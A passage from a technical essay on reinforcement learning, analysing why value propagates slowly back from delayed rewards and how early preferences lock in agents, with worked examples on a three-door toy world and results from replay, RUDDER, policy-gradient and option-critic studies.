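The same recurrence describes a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. To have at least $d$ heads after $k$ tosses, you need at least $d$ heads before a final tail, or at least $d-1$ before a final head. The estimate is therefore

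$$Q_k(d) = \gamma^{d-1}\,P\big(\text{Binomial}(k,\alpha) \ge d\big).$$

The factor $\gamma^{d-1}$ is the correct value of the state, and the probability is the share of that value that has arrived so far. For a state ten moves from the reward and a learning rate of 0.1, the shares are:

| Traversals | Share of the final value |
|---|---|
| 10 | one ten-billionth |
| 20 | 0.0007% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 55% |
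| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 99.6% |

The share passes one half when the expected number of heads, $\alpha k$, is close to $d$, which takes about $d/\alpha$ traversals. Value therefore spreads backward at about $\alpha$ states per traversal. After 100 traversals, a state five moves from the reward has 98 per cent of its final value, a state fifteen moves away has 7 per cent, and a state twenty moves away has 0.2 per cent.

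With a learning rate of 1, the front would advance a full state each time. That works well if a move always has the same outcome. If outcomes vary, each estimate reflects only the latest outcome, so designers usually choose a much lower rate and accept slower propagation.

### The race between the doors

In the three-door world, the agent follows the same route every time it goes through Door A. The route reaches the reward in six moves, counting the door, so the door's estimate turns positive on the sixth visit, whatever the learning rate.

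Door B takes longer because the agent keeps falling off the ledge. If it moves at random, its first complete crossing takes 16 visits on average. The move out of the last cell then has a positive estimate. To pass this value back one cell, the agent has to advance from the third cell again, which takes 8 more visits on average. The second cell takes another 4, the first takes 2 and the door itself takes 1. The total is

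$$16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 \text{ visits.}$$

Door C needs between 15 and 50 visits on average. An exact figure is harder to calculate because an agent that steps back and forth can pass value across several cells in one visit.

If the agent chooses between the doors at random, Door A's estimate turns positive before Door B's about 98 per cent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, Door A's estimate is about 0.0000002 when it first turns positive, roughly a millionth of its correct value. A greedy agent would still choose Door A, because it picks the door with the highest estimate and the others are still at zero.

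This rule holds strictly only for a table. A neural network's estimates contain errors far larger than that, so its first preference may have nothing to do with the reward. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* adds that a network learns even before the first reward. Each update pulls the estimate for one state towards the estimate for the next, so the network begins to represent neighbouring states similarly. Once all the estimates have fallen to zero, this learning stops too.

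The figure of 31 visits also depends on the agent learning nothing from its falls. A Q-learner does learn from them, and if it makes no random slips on the ledge, its estimate for Door B turns positive after about 8 visits on average and 9 at most. If we ignore Door C, Door A still wins this closer race about 72 per cent of the time.

### Why penalties travel more slowly

A reward propagates back through a state once the agent has found one action there that leads to it, but a penalty does so only if every action there leads to it and the agent has tried them all. This is why the agent on the bridge had to fall eleven times to learn about a short dead end.

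The difference grows with the number of actions. With the full Atari set of 18 actions, the agent has to try all 18 in a state before the penalty can move back another state. Even then, it passes back only the highest of the 18 value estimates, which is often the one it has updated least.

### Is the delay exponential?

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) makes the much stronger claim that temporal-difference methods, which include Q-learning and Sarsa, need exponentially many updates to correct their estimates when a reward is delayed. If so, distant rewards would be almost impossible to learn from even after the agent had found them.

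Their theorem assumes zero initial estimates, a reward only at the end of the episode, and no discounting. It shows that the first update to reach a state $d$ moves from the reward is only $\alpha^d$ times the reward. The binomial formula gives the same figure after $d$ traversals. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 10$, the first update is one ten-billionth of the reward, as in the table above.

Later updates are much larger than the first, because the estimates further along the route have grown by then. A tiny first update therefore does not mean that the agent needs exponentially many updates. On a fixed route with a constant learning rate, the estimate at the start reaches half its final value after about $d/\alpha$ traversals. Each traversal contains $d$ updates, so the total is about $d^2/\alpha$. Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat the fixed route as a separate case, which they call "superquadratic"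 on the basis of earlier work. They focus on an agent whose route varies, but the theorem does not give the number of updates such an agent needs.

The delay does become exponential under other assumptions. Suppose the agent uses a learning rate of $1/i$ on its $i$-th visit, so that each estimate is a plain average of all its targets. The coin now lands heads with probability $1/i$ on toss $i$, and the expected number of heads after $k$ tosses is

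$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k} \approx \ln k + 0.58.$$

The logarithm grows so slowly that a state ten moves from the reward needs roughly 9,000 traversals to reach half its value, compared with just under 100 at a constant rate of 0.1. With the averaging rate, each additional move multiplies the number of traversals by about 2.7. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also cite earlier work that found this rate exponentially slow. The rate meets the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof, so a guarantee that the estimates will eventually be correct is little help in predicting how long they will take.

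An agent can also need exponentially many visits because it rarely repeats the route. On a ledge of $L$ cells, random play takes $2^L$ visits on average to find the reward and another $2^L - 1$ to pass its value back to the door. Propagation about doubles the total time, but the exponential growth comes from random play rather than from the one-step update.

### Longer updates

The most direct remedy is to let each update look further ahead. An $n$-step return adds up the next $n$ rewards before it relies on an estimate:

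$$G^{(n)} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n V(s_n)$$

Here $V(s_n)$ is the estimated value of the state reached after $n$ moves. On a single route, value now moves back $n$ states per traversal. With $n = 5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, a state ten moves from the reward reaches half its final value after about 17 traversals. If $n$ is at least the length of the episode, the first traversal updates every state on the route.

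An eligibility trace avoids a sharp cut-off. The agent records the state-action pairs it has recently visited and updates all of them whenever a reward or a new estimate differs from its prediction. The update shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ for each step back, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the common choice $\lambda = 0.9$, a pair nine steps back receives about 35 per cent of the full update, and one fifty steps back about 0.3 per cent. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that this decay is exponential too. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves only the decay from the discount $\gamma$ and makes the update depend on the whole return.

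A longer return includes everything that happened along the way, and much of that can be luck. It also includes the agent's own random steps, which is how the Monte Carlo learner in the previous section came to avoid Door B after a fall. Watkins's version of Q-learning with traces handles these random steps by erasing the trace whenever the agent takes an action that its estimates do not favour. An agent that explores a lot therefore erases its traces often and loses much of the speed they were supposed to provide.

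### Replaying stored moves

Many agents store their moves and reuse them for later updates, a method called experience replay. They can then pass a reward back to earlier states without repeating the route. The speed of this process depends on the order in which the agent picks the stored moves.

DQN picks the past moves it learns from uniformly at random. Lee, Choi and Chung (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update*, identify two problems with this. The agent seldom picks the rare move that earned a reward. Early in training, most of the moves it picks earn zero and lead to a state whose estimated value is zero, so the agent learns nothing from them.

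Lee and colleagues give an example with four states in a row and one stored episode of five moves, in which the agent steps back once on its way to the reward. Replaying the moves from last to first gives the agent the optimal route after five updates. If the agent instead draws moves at random, it must draw the move from the third state to the fourth, then the one from the second to the third, then the one from the first to the second. With a learning rate of 1, this takes 12.5 draws on average, and they find that the agent needs more than 40 to be nearly certain of learning the route.

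Reverse replay has also helped in other settings. *Reverse Experience Replay* (2019) describes a grid with one good and one bad ending, where backward replay brings the value estimates close to their true values in as many samples as there are visited states. In *Model-Based and Model-Free Replay Mechanisms for Reinforcement Learning in Neurorobotics*, a simulated rat ran a maze of T-shaped junctions and could replay its moves only while it waited at the start. After three trials, one of them a failure, its value estimates already rose steadily from the start to the reward.

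In prioritised replay, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the agent picks moves to replay at random but favours those whose estimates were further from their targets. At first only the rewarded move has a large error. Once the agent corrects that error, the preceding move has a large one, so replay tends to work backward even though no order is imposed. But a move with an erratic outcome also keeps producing large errors, and the agent can waste much of its replay on noise.

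An agent can also replay moves from a learned model of the environment. Dyna-Q follows each real move with $K$ updates on moves from the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets up a test of this on a 6-by-9 maze, with a learning rate of 0.1 and zero initial values. An ordinary Q-learner first reaches the goal essentially by random walk, which takes several hundred steps. Extra updates cannot shorten that search, because every stored reward is still zero. After 1,000 steps the test moves the opening in the wall. This makes the agent's model wrong, and the agent may keep replaying a route that no longer exists.

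### Episodic backward update

Backward replay is riskier when a neural network estimates the values. The network tends to give similar values to consecutive states, and the maximum in the update tends to select estimates that are too high. If the agent works backward through an episode, it copies each overestimate into the next target, where the error can grow. DQN samples transitions at random partly to guard against this.

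Lee and colleagues' method, episodic backward update, replays a whole episode in reverse but limits how far each new value counts. As it moves back through the episode, the agent mixes the value it has just calculated with the network's old estimate for the same action:

$$\tilde{Q} \leftarrow \beta\,y + (1-\beta)\,\tilde{Q}$$

Here $y$ is the new value and $\tilde{Q}$ the old estimate. When the diffusion factor $\beta$ is 1, the full value passes back at every step, and when it is 0, the method becomes ordinary one-step learning on a whole episode. Lee and colleagues prove that the tabular version converges when outcomes are deterministic, and when they are random if $\beta$ is small enough. Both proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

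They tested the method in mazes of 10 by 10 cells with walls in random positions. The agent saw its coordinates as two images of handwritten digits, earned 1,000 at the goal and lost 1 for each collision with a wall. For each density of walls, they trained 50 agents in 50 different mazes. The table gives the agent's path length after 100,000 steps as a multiple of the shortest path, with the median first and the mean in brackets. The $n$-step agent used returns over the whole episode.

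| Cells with walls | Backward update | One-step DQN | $n$-step DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.42 (5.44) | 9.25 (14.40) | 2.24 (3.26) |
| 30% | 3.03 (8.14) | 21.03 (25.63) | 3.32 (8.88) |
| 40% | 2.52 (8.61) | 22.71 (25.45) | 3.50 (8.96) |
| 50% | 2.34 (5.51) | 16.62 (22.36) | 3.12 (11.32) |

One-step learning was far behind in every row, which is good evidence that slow propagation was limiting it. The difference between the two faster methods is less clear. The $n$-step agent did better in the most open mazes, the means were close at 30 and 40 per cent, and backward update was clearly better only at 50 per cent. Dense walls create bottlenecks where one wrong turn sets the agent back a long way, and backward update can use the best known action at every step, whereas the $n$-step return depends on whatever the agent did.

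By 200,000 steps, all three methods had reached a median of 1, the shortest path. Slow propagation delayed the one-step agents in these mazes but did not trap them, as expected when the goal is the only reward. Across 49 Atari games, backward update needed 5 per cent of DQN's experience to match its mean score relative to human players, and 10 per cent to match its median.

### Moving the reward itself

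RUDDER, proposed by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, gives the agent the reward earlier. A neural network with memory reads each episode and, after every move, predicts the episode's total return. The agent's reward for each move is the change in that prediction. If picking up a key raises the predicted return from 10 to 60, the agent gets 50 at once, even if the game gives the reward hundreds of moves later.

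The redistributed rewards add up to the original return, with a correction at the end for any error in the prediction, so the best policy stays the same. If the predictions are perfect, the expected reward for a move is the difference between two successive Q-values:

$$E[R_{t+1}] = q(s_t,a_t) - q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

No expected reward remains for later moves, and the agent can learn the value of an action simply by averaging what it receives immediately.

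One of the tasks used to test RUDDER resembles an exploration trap. The agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect the reward. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. Until the value of the final reward has propagated back 18 moves, the wrong choice looks better by 100. The agent's position after the second move is random, so the value also has to spread over many routes. In a comparison over 100 trials, RUDDER learned this task significantly faster than Q-learning and Sarsa with traces. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe its advantage as exponential, but this is their interpretation of the learning times and their theorem does not prove it.

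The advantage was smaller outside these tasks. On 52 Atari games with three random seeds each, adding RUDDER to PPO raised the final score in 29 games and lowered it in 23. RUDDER helped considerably in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. They warn that the extra network takes time to train, has trouble with very long episodes, and can introduce false rewards. The network also needs episodes in which the delayed reward occurred. RUDDER saves such episodes when the agent finds them and can also use human demonstrations, but redistribution cannot reveal a reward that appears in neither.

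### Faster propagation can favour the trap

These methods speed up learning from any reward, including the +0.2 behind Door A. If the agent replays every episode backward with a learning rate of 1 as soon as the episode ends, Door A gets a positive estimate after one visit, and Door B gets one after the first complete crossing. The table compares this with one-step updates and omits Door C.

| Behaviour on the ledge | Updates | Average visits needed, A | Average visits needed, B | Door A turns positive first |
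|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | One-step | 6 | 31 | 98% |
| Random | Backward replay | 1 | 16 | 94% |
| Learns from falls | One-step | 6 | 8.2 | 72% |
| Learns from falls | Backward replay | 1 | 3.7 | 88% |

Backward replay slightly improves Door B's chances if the agent moves at random, but makes them considerably worse if the agent learns from its falls. One-step updates keep Door A's value at zero for six visits, and during that time the agent keeps choosing between the doors at random and practises on the ledge. Backward replay ends this period the first time the agent enters Door A.

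The second premise therefore needs a qualification. Value does return to the start through repeated visits, but the slowness of this process favours short routes that the agent completes reliably, and these are not always in the poorer region. It also delays the agent in settling on a route. In the neuroscience simulation described in the first section, slower learners likewise explored more before they settled.

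### Sudden learning in mazes

Mice in a labyrinth can improve suddenly, although we might expect gradual improvement if value spreads gradually. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* reports that the average learning curve for reaching a water port looked smooth, while each animal improved rapidly at a different time. At least half the animals changed their policy abruptly and began taking efficient, direct paths to the water.

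The "reinforcement wave" account explains how small, gradual updates could produce such a jump. Suppose an animal has learned the correct turns near the water but still wanders elsewhere. Whenever it reaches the familiar part, it goes straight to the water, which strengthens the values it has learned for that part and extends them to the junction before it. As its behaviour improves, the animal gets more of the experience that improves it further. In a tree-like maze, this feedback creates a steep front of value that moves backward from the goal. An animal starting at the entrance behaves much as before until the front arrives, then suddenly takes the direct path.

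The binomial formula also describes a moving front, but it leaves out the feedback because it assumes the agent walks the whole route every time. That front widens as it travels, whereas the feedback keeps the wave steep.

A sudden improvement is compatible with one-step learning, but the mice may have learned in some other way. An animal that maps the maze and plans a route could also improve suddenly. Because of the wave, an artificial agent's learning curve can stay flat while the agent makes progress far from the start. Averaging over many runs can also hide the jumps, as it did with the mice.

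### Finding a reward and learning to seek it

The September 2026 audit of DeepSea in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* tests whether lasting success follows discovery. The table adds DQN, the random policy and a greater depth to the earlier account of A2C at depths 12 and 14. Each run lasted about 12,000 episodes, and "final success" is the success rate near the end of training, averaged over roughly the middle half of the runs.

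| Depth | A2C: found reward | A2C: final success | DQN: found reward | DQN: final success | Random policy: found reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 of 15 | 0.89 | 13 of 15 | 0.74 | 100 of 100 |
| 14 | 12 of 15 | 0 | 5 of 15 | 0.08 | 75 of 100 |
| 16 | 5 of 15 | 0 | 3 of 15 | 0 | 32 of 100 |

At depth 14, A2C found the reward in 80 per cent of runs and the random policy in 75 per cent, so A2C probably found it by luck. The random policy's results at all three depths fit an environment that requires one fewer correct choice than its depth. On that assumption, random play at depth 14 finds the reward only about 1.5 times on average in 12,000 episodes. Many of the A2C runs that found the reward may have found it only once or twice.

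Slow one-step propagation is unlikely to explain what happened next. This version of A2C used a form of trace with a discount of 0.997 and a decay of 0.95. Over 13 steps, the weight is $(0.997 \times 0.95)^{13}$, or about 0.49, so the first move received almost half of the prediction error from the reward on the first success. But A2C learns from each batch once and then discards it. A single success changed the policy a little, and thousands of episodes followed in which moving right brought only the small penalty.

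DQN stores its past experience, and it did better than A2C after finding the reward. In a separate set of 15 runs at depth 14, A2C recorded a positive score at some point in 7 runs but solved the task in none. DQN recorded one in 5 runs and solved the task in 4. Its memory held 100,000 moves, more than half of a run, so it could learn from one success many times. These numbers are small, and the audit may have missed brief successes because it logged scores only at intervals. The two methods also explore differently. The contrast still suggests that storing a rare success matters more here than how many states a single update can reach.

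DQN found the reward less often than the random policy did, probably because it reduced its random exploration to 5 per cent over the first fifth of training. It could reuse a success stored in its replay memory, but only after exploration had led it to the reward.

### What replay cannot supply

Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, measured this limit in a different kind of system. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) builds objects piece by piece and learns to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward, so it should find every good region rather than settle on one. The researchers trained it to build eight-letter strings from a four-letter alphabet. Only 65,536 such strings exist, so they could check exactly which good regions it had found.

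The methods differed only in the source of half of each training batch. Two added strings that the system might never have built itself, either drawn uniformly from all possible strings or supplied by a second network acting as a teacher. Another two reused strings the system had already built, giving some more weight than others. A control used only the system's current output.

When good strings were common, every method found all the good regions. When good strings were rare, the injecting methods found 98.7 to 100 per cent of the good regions, the two methods that reused old strings found 35 to 76 per cent, and the control found 17 to 81 per cent. The control did better than both reuse methods in three of the four kinds of task.

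The hardest task gave the same tiny reward to 92 per cent of strings. A system that trained on its own output could settle on one of these low-reward strings, predict its reward perfectly and have no error left to correct. One reuse method spent up to 93 per cent of its samples on strings one letter away from a low-reward string. The method that reused high-reward strings matched the desired probabilities more closely overall than uniform injection did but found only 39 per cent of the good regions, so a method can fit well overall and still miss whole regions.

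The GFlowNet does not use Q-learning, and uniform injection was possible only because the researchers could write down any string. A robot cannot place itself in a random state of the world, and an agent at the entrance to a corridor has to walk to the far end. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how an agent should explore. It does support the narrower point that prioritised replay, backward updates and redistributed rewards can only use experience the agent already has. If the agent has never crossed the ledge behind Door B, none of them can give it the +1.

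## How early visits shape what the agent comes to prefer

The third premise, that an early preference keeps the agent from getting the experience that would correct it, seems to conflict with Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem. If the estimates of tabular Q-learning become correct from any starting point, the reward the agent found first should make no difference in the end.

### What the convergence theorem requires

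The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The successive learning rates for each entry in the table, $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$, must also satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition lets the updates undo a starting error of any size. The second makes the updates shrink fast enough for random variation in the outcomes to average out. A constant learning rate fails the second condition, but this does no harm in the three-door world because every move there has a fixed outcome.

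An agent that will try every action infinitely often may still take far too long to learn. Suppose a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has settled on Door A, which it correctly values at 0.19, while its estimate for Door B is still zero. By the binomial formula for a fixed route, Door B's estimate passes 0.19 after 32 complete crossings of the ledge. The agent falls about three times while it learns the way, so it needs about 35 visits. Until then, it opens Door B only when it picks a door at random, so the wait depends on how $\varepsilon$ changes in the hall.

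| $\varepsilon$ on the $n$-th visit to the hall | Episodes until Door B overtakes Door A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 1,050 |
| 0.01 | About 10,500 |
| $1/n$ | More than $10^{45}$ |
| $1/n^2$ | Almost certainly never |

If $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/n$ in every state, the agent meets the theorem's condition, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without bound. The estimates are certain to become correct, but no one could run the training long enough to reach that point. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/n^2$, the sum is finite and the theorem no longer applies. Over an unlimited number of episodes, the agent picks Door B at random about 0.55 times on average, and has a better than even chance of never opening that door again.

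Whether the agent stays locked in therefore depends on how long training lasts compared with how long the correction takes. With a constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this agent stops preferring Door A within about a thousand episodes, which is quick in a simulator. If the ledge were 50 cells long, or if the designer lowered $\varepsilon$ soon after the start, the agent could still be choosing Door A when training ends.

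The theorem also covers only tables. A neural network can lose a correct estimate again through catastrophic forgetting, as Lipton and colleagues' agents did.

### The hot stove effect

The feedback between an agent's estimates and its visits corrects overestimates, because the agent keeps visiting the region, but leaves underestimates in place, because the agent stays away.

Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, named this the hot stove effect in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold.

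Suppose an agent can visit two regions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so it is the better choice, with an average of 0.6. The agent tries each region once and then always goes to the one with the higher average reward so far, choosing the variable region if they tie.

It leaves the variable region as soon as the zeros there outnumber the ones. Let $x$ be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.4 it happens on the first visit. With probability 0.6 the first visit gives a 1, and the zeros then have to gain two places, one after the other, each with probability $x$:

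$$x = 0.4 + 0.6x^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the probability is the smaller one. Two thirds of agents abandon the better region and never return, because their unfavorable average for it can no longer change.

If the chance of a reward in the variable region is 0.4 instead, that region is the worse choice. The equation becomes $x = 0.6 + 0.4x^2$, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is 1, so every agent leaves, after five visits on average. An agent that starts out overestimating the region always corrects its estimate, whereas most agents that faced the better version ended up underestimating it and never corrected that.

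Random exploration also corrects this error, at a speed that depends on $\varepsilon$. An agent that has just abandoned the better region needs five more visits on average before it has seen as many ones as zeros there. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it visits the region about once every 20 steps, so this takes about 100 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it takes about 10,000.

Lock-in therefore tends to favour safe regions, where rewards vary little and early bad results are unlikely. The "Boring Areas Trap" is one example. Another is the on-policy learner's avoidance of Door B after an early fall.

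Early visits alone don't create a lasting preference for a dangerous region, because an agent that keeps going there also keeps experiencing the harm. The preference can last if the harm rarely occurs in training, as with a shortcut that causes one accident in a thousand trips. It can also last if the agent's neural network forgets the harm or fails to learn from it.

The agent may also estimate the danger accurately but underestimate every better option. If the hall had a fourth door that immediately gave +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, that door would be worth 0.2 on average, slightly more than Door A. An agent that had never got through Doors B and C would settle on the fourth door and be harmed on about two visits in five. More visits to it wouldn't change the agent's preference, because the errors are in its estimates for Doors B and C.

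### Early commitment in policy-gradient methods

Q-learning chooses actions by comparing their estimated values. Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly, and they can commit to a poor action after a few samples even when the action's reward never varies.

In the simplest version, the agent stores a number $\theta(a)$ for each action and chooses action $a$ with the softmax probability

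$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_c e^{\theta(c)}}.$$

After each action, the agent subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward. The action becomes more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The baseline does not change the average update over all the actions the agent might take. But the agent takes only one action at a time, and the baseline determines whether a mediocre reward makes that action more or less likely.

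Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied a two-armed bandit, a single-state task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, called arms. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. With a baseline of −1, both rewards are above it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever arm it has just chosen.

They used natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update to account for how strongly it changes the policy. In this bandit, the rescaling divides the update by the probability of the chosen arm. Let $p$ be the probability of the good arm, $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, and $\alpha$ the step size. Choosing the good arm raises $\theta$ by $2\alpha/p$, and choosing the bad arm lowers it by $\alpha/(1-p)$.

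Suppose the two arms start out equally likely and the step size is 1. If the first choice is bad, the log-odds fall to −2 and the probability of a second bad choice is 88 per cent. After a second bad choice it is 96 per cent, and after a third 98.5 per cent. The chance that the agent never picks the good arm at all is the product of all these probabilities:

$$0.5 \times 0.881 \times 0.958 \times 0.985 \times \dots \approx 0.41$$

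| Step size | Chance of choosing the bad arm forever |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 41% |

Small step sizes make the failure much rarer because the agent almost always tries the good arm before it settles on one. Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, running the bandit 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the bad arm was 5 per cent with the smallest step size, 14 per cent with the middle one and 22 per cent with the largest. Runs with larger step sizes also settled sooner.

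Ordinary policy gradient omits the rescaling, so each bad choice lowers $\theta$ by $\alpha p$, and the steps shrink as the good arm becomes less likely. After $t$ bad choices in a row, $p$ is roughly $1/(\alpha t)$. The sum of these probabilities over $t$ is infinite, so the run must end at some point. Under natural policy gradient, $p$ falls exponentially and the sum is finite, so the run can last forever.

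*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general measure of this difference, the committal rate. If the agent samples the same action $a$ at every step, the committal rate for $a$ is the largest power $\kappa$ for which the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^{\kappa}$, where $t$ is the number of steps. It is 1 for ordinary softmax policy gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient. Mei and colleagues proved that a method is not guaranteed to find the best action if its committal rate for any worse action is above 1.

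Mei and colleagues studied a broad class of methods that learn only from their own actions and have no outside information about which action is best. They showed that such a method cannot both be certain to reach the best policy and have some chance of settling on a single action faster than at a rate of $1/t$. This conflict would disappear if the agent could calculate the exact gradient over all actions instead of sampling them. Natural policy gradient would then converge to the best policy exponentially fast, while ordinary policy gradient would converge only at the rate $1/t$.

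These proofs assume that each action's reward has no noise. The failures carry over to larger problems, because a bandit is a special case of those problems. The guarantee for ordinary policy gradient, like the one for Q-learning, doesn't limit how long convergence can take. Chung and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradient, too, could stay close to the bad arm when the baseline was negative.

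#### How much depends on the baseline

A baseline of −1 is an odd choice when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would make every update in this bandit favour the good arm. But Mei and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient can fail even without a baseline if every reward is positive, because taking any action then makes that action more likely.

Chung and colleagues also built a bandit in which the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates can fail. The arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and in their runs the best arm began with a probability of 0.6 per cent. The minimum-variance baseline can lie below 0.7, in which case choosing the second-best arm makes that arm more likely to be chosen again, and some runs settled on it. With a higher baseline, which gave the updates more variance, every run settled on the best arm.

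Most practical methods use another baseline, an estimate of the current policy's average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient with this "state value" baseline does reach the best policy, at a rate of $1/t$. In the three-armed example, the second-best arm may become more likely at first, but as the agent chooses it most of the time, the average reward approaches 0.7. Choosing that arm then hardly changes the policy, while the best arm's reward remains well above the baseline. The baseline works because it makes the updates less aggressive, even though their variance can still grow without limit.

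This weakens Mei and colleagues' argument that PPO and a related method, TRPO, must sometimes fail because they derive from natural policy gradient, which would explain why the same program can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. Both methods usually subtract an estimate of the state value as a baseline, so the proof that natural policy gradient sometimes fails without a baseline does not apply to them directly. Early in training, however, that estimate may be badly wrong, and when reward is sparse the agent has little to base it on.

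Two remedies do not rely on a good baseline. The first is to run several agents and keep the best. If each agent fails independently 22 per cent of the time, three agents will all fail about 1 per cent of the time. The second is to choose actions with a separate exploration policy and correct the updates for the difference between that policy and the one being learned. Chung and colleagues proved that this works with any bounded baseline if the exploration policy's smallest action probability at step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$, shrinks slowly enough that $t\varepsilon_t^2$ grows without limit. An $\varepsilon_t$ of $t^{-1/3}$ meets this condition, but $1/t$ does not.

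#### Four rooms and three goals

Chung and colleagues tested whether early commitment matters beyond bandits by placing an agent in a 10 by 10 grid of four rooms. The two rooms next to the starting room contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room contained a goal worth 1. The agent had to pass the less rewarding goals to reach the best one. They averaged 50 runs for each baseline.

With lower baselines, the agents' actions became predictable sooner and their returns were often lower. With the lowest baseline, the agents settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the agents got higher returns, but their actions stayed somewhat random, so they did not quite reach the best policy.

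Chung and colleagues calculated the exact Q-values of the current policy for every update, so slow backward propagation of reward could not have caused the failures. Early commitment alone was enough to keep an agent from the best goal. An agent can also commit to wandering before it has found any reward worth returning for, so early commitment did not always lead to the nearest goal.

### Policy necrosis

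An agent can lock in its preferences separately in each state. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, found this in option-critic, a method in which the agent learns several sub-policies, called options, and a rule for switching between them. Earlier work had shown that option-critic performs better with more options. Liu and Jing traced most of this improvement to a defect within each option, which they call policy necrosis.

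Each option divides its stored numbers by a temperature, then chooses actions by a softmax over the results. An action's advantage is the amount by which its value exceeds the option's current value in that state. The original method sets the temperature to 0.001 and the learning rate to 0.25, so an advantage shifts the softmax's inputs by 250 times its size.

Take a state with four equally likely actions. If the agent tries one of them and measures an advantage $A$, the new probability of that action is

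$$\frac{e^{250A}}{e^{250A} + 3}.$$

An advantage of 0.008 raises an action's probability from 25 to 71 per cent, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it above 99.9 per cent. Under sparse reward, the first advantage in a state comes from value estimates that contain almost no information, so the option settles on a more or less arbitrary action.

Once the agent strongly prefers one action, that preference is hard to reverse. The update for an action is proportional to one minus its probability, so the update for the preferred action is practically zero, whatever reward follows. The other actions would still cause large updates, but the agent almost never takes them.

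Liu and Jing trained agents in FourRooms, a maze of 104 cells with a goal in one doorway. They called an option necrotic in a cell if it had committed to an action that no optimal policy would take there. In one version of the task, a typical option was necrotic in about 59 per cent of cells.

The experimenters then tested whether exploration could undo the damage. They trained each agent for 500 episodes without random actions inside its options, then made two copies of its complete state and continued training both. One copy carried on as before, and the other took a random action 10 per cent of the time. The learning rule was otherwise the same. They tested both copies with this exploration switched off, so the results reflect what each had learned. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal after 1,000 episodes, averaged over five versions of the maze that differ in how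 random the outcomes of the agent's moves are. There were 350 pairs of copies for each number of options.

| Options | Without exploration | With exploration restored | Pairs in which exploration helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 of 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 of 350 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 of 350 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 of 350 |

Agents with one option recovered quickly once exploration was restored. They needed 318.7 steps at the moment of copying, 156.1 after ten episodes of exploration and 76.6 after a hundred. By then they did as well as agents with eight options that had never explored.

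Extra options helped because they failed in different places. In the version where a typical option was necrotic in 59 per cent of cells, using eight options did not change that share, but all eight were necrotic in only 3.9 per cent of cells. Once exploration had repaired the single option, adding more did not help and made the route slightly longer.

This is unusually good evidence of lock-in because the two copies were identical until one of them began to take random actions. The case also meets the test for an exploration trap, since new experience corrected the fault without any change to the reward or the learning rule.

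The temperature of 0.001 is extreme, and most agents do not commit after a single update. But Liu and Jing found a similar failure with neural networks in two continuous versions of the maze, one of which used a temperature of 0.5. With one option, the agents took 977 and 970 steps out of a maximum of 1,000. Epsilon-greedy exploration reduced the counts to 299 and 250, and a bonus for random actions reduced them to 207 and 156. These figures come from the last 100 training episodes, so they include the agents' random steps.

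Counting necrotic cells requires knowing the best actions in every cell. Researchers can calculate these in a small maze, but not in a video game or for a robot.

### When the network stops learning

In all the cases so far, the right experience would have corrected the agent, but a deep neural network may fail to improve even when it gets that experience.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe a tendency to fit the first experiences so closely that later learning suffers. They demonstrated it by using SAC, an algorithm that stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to run.

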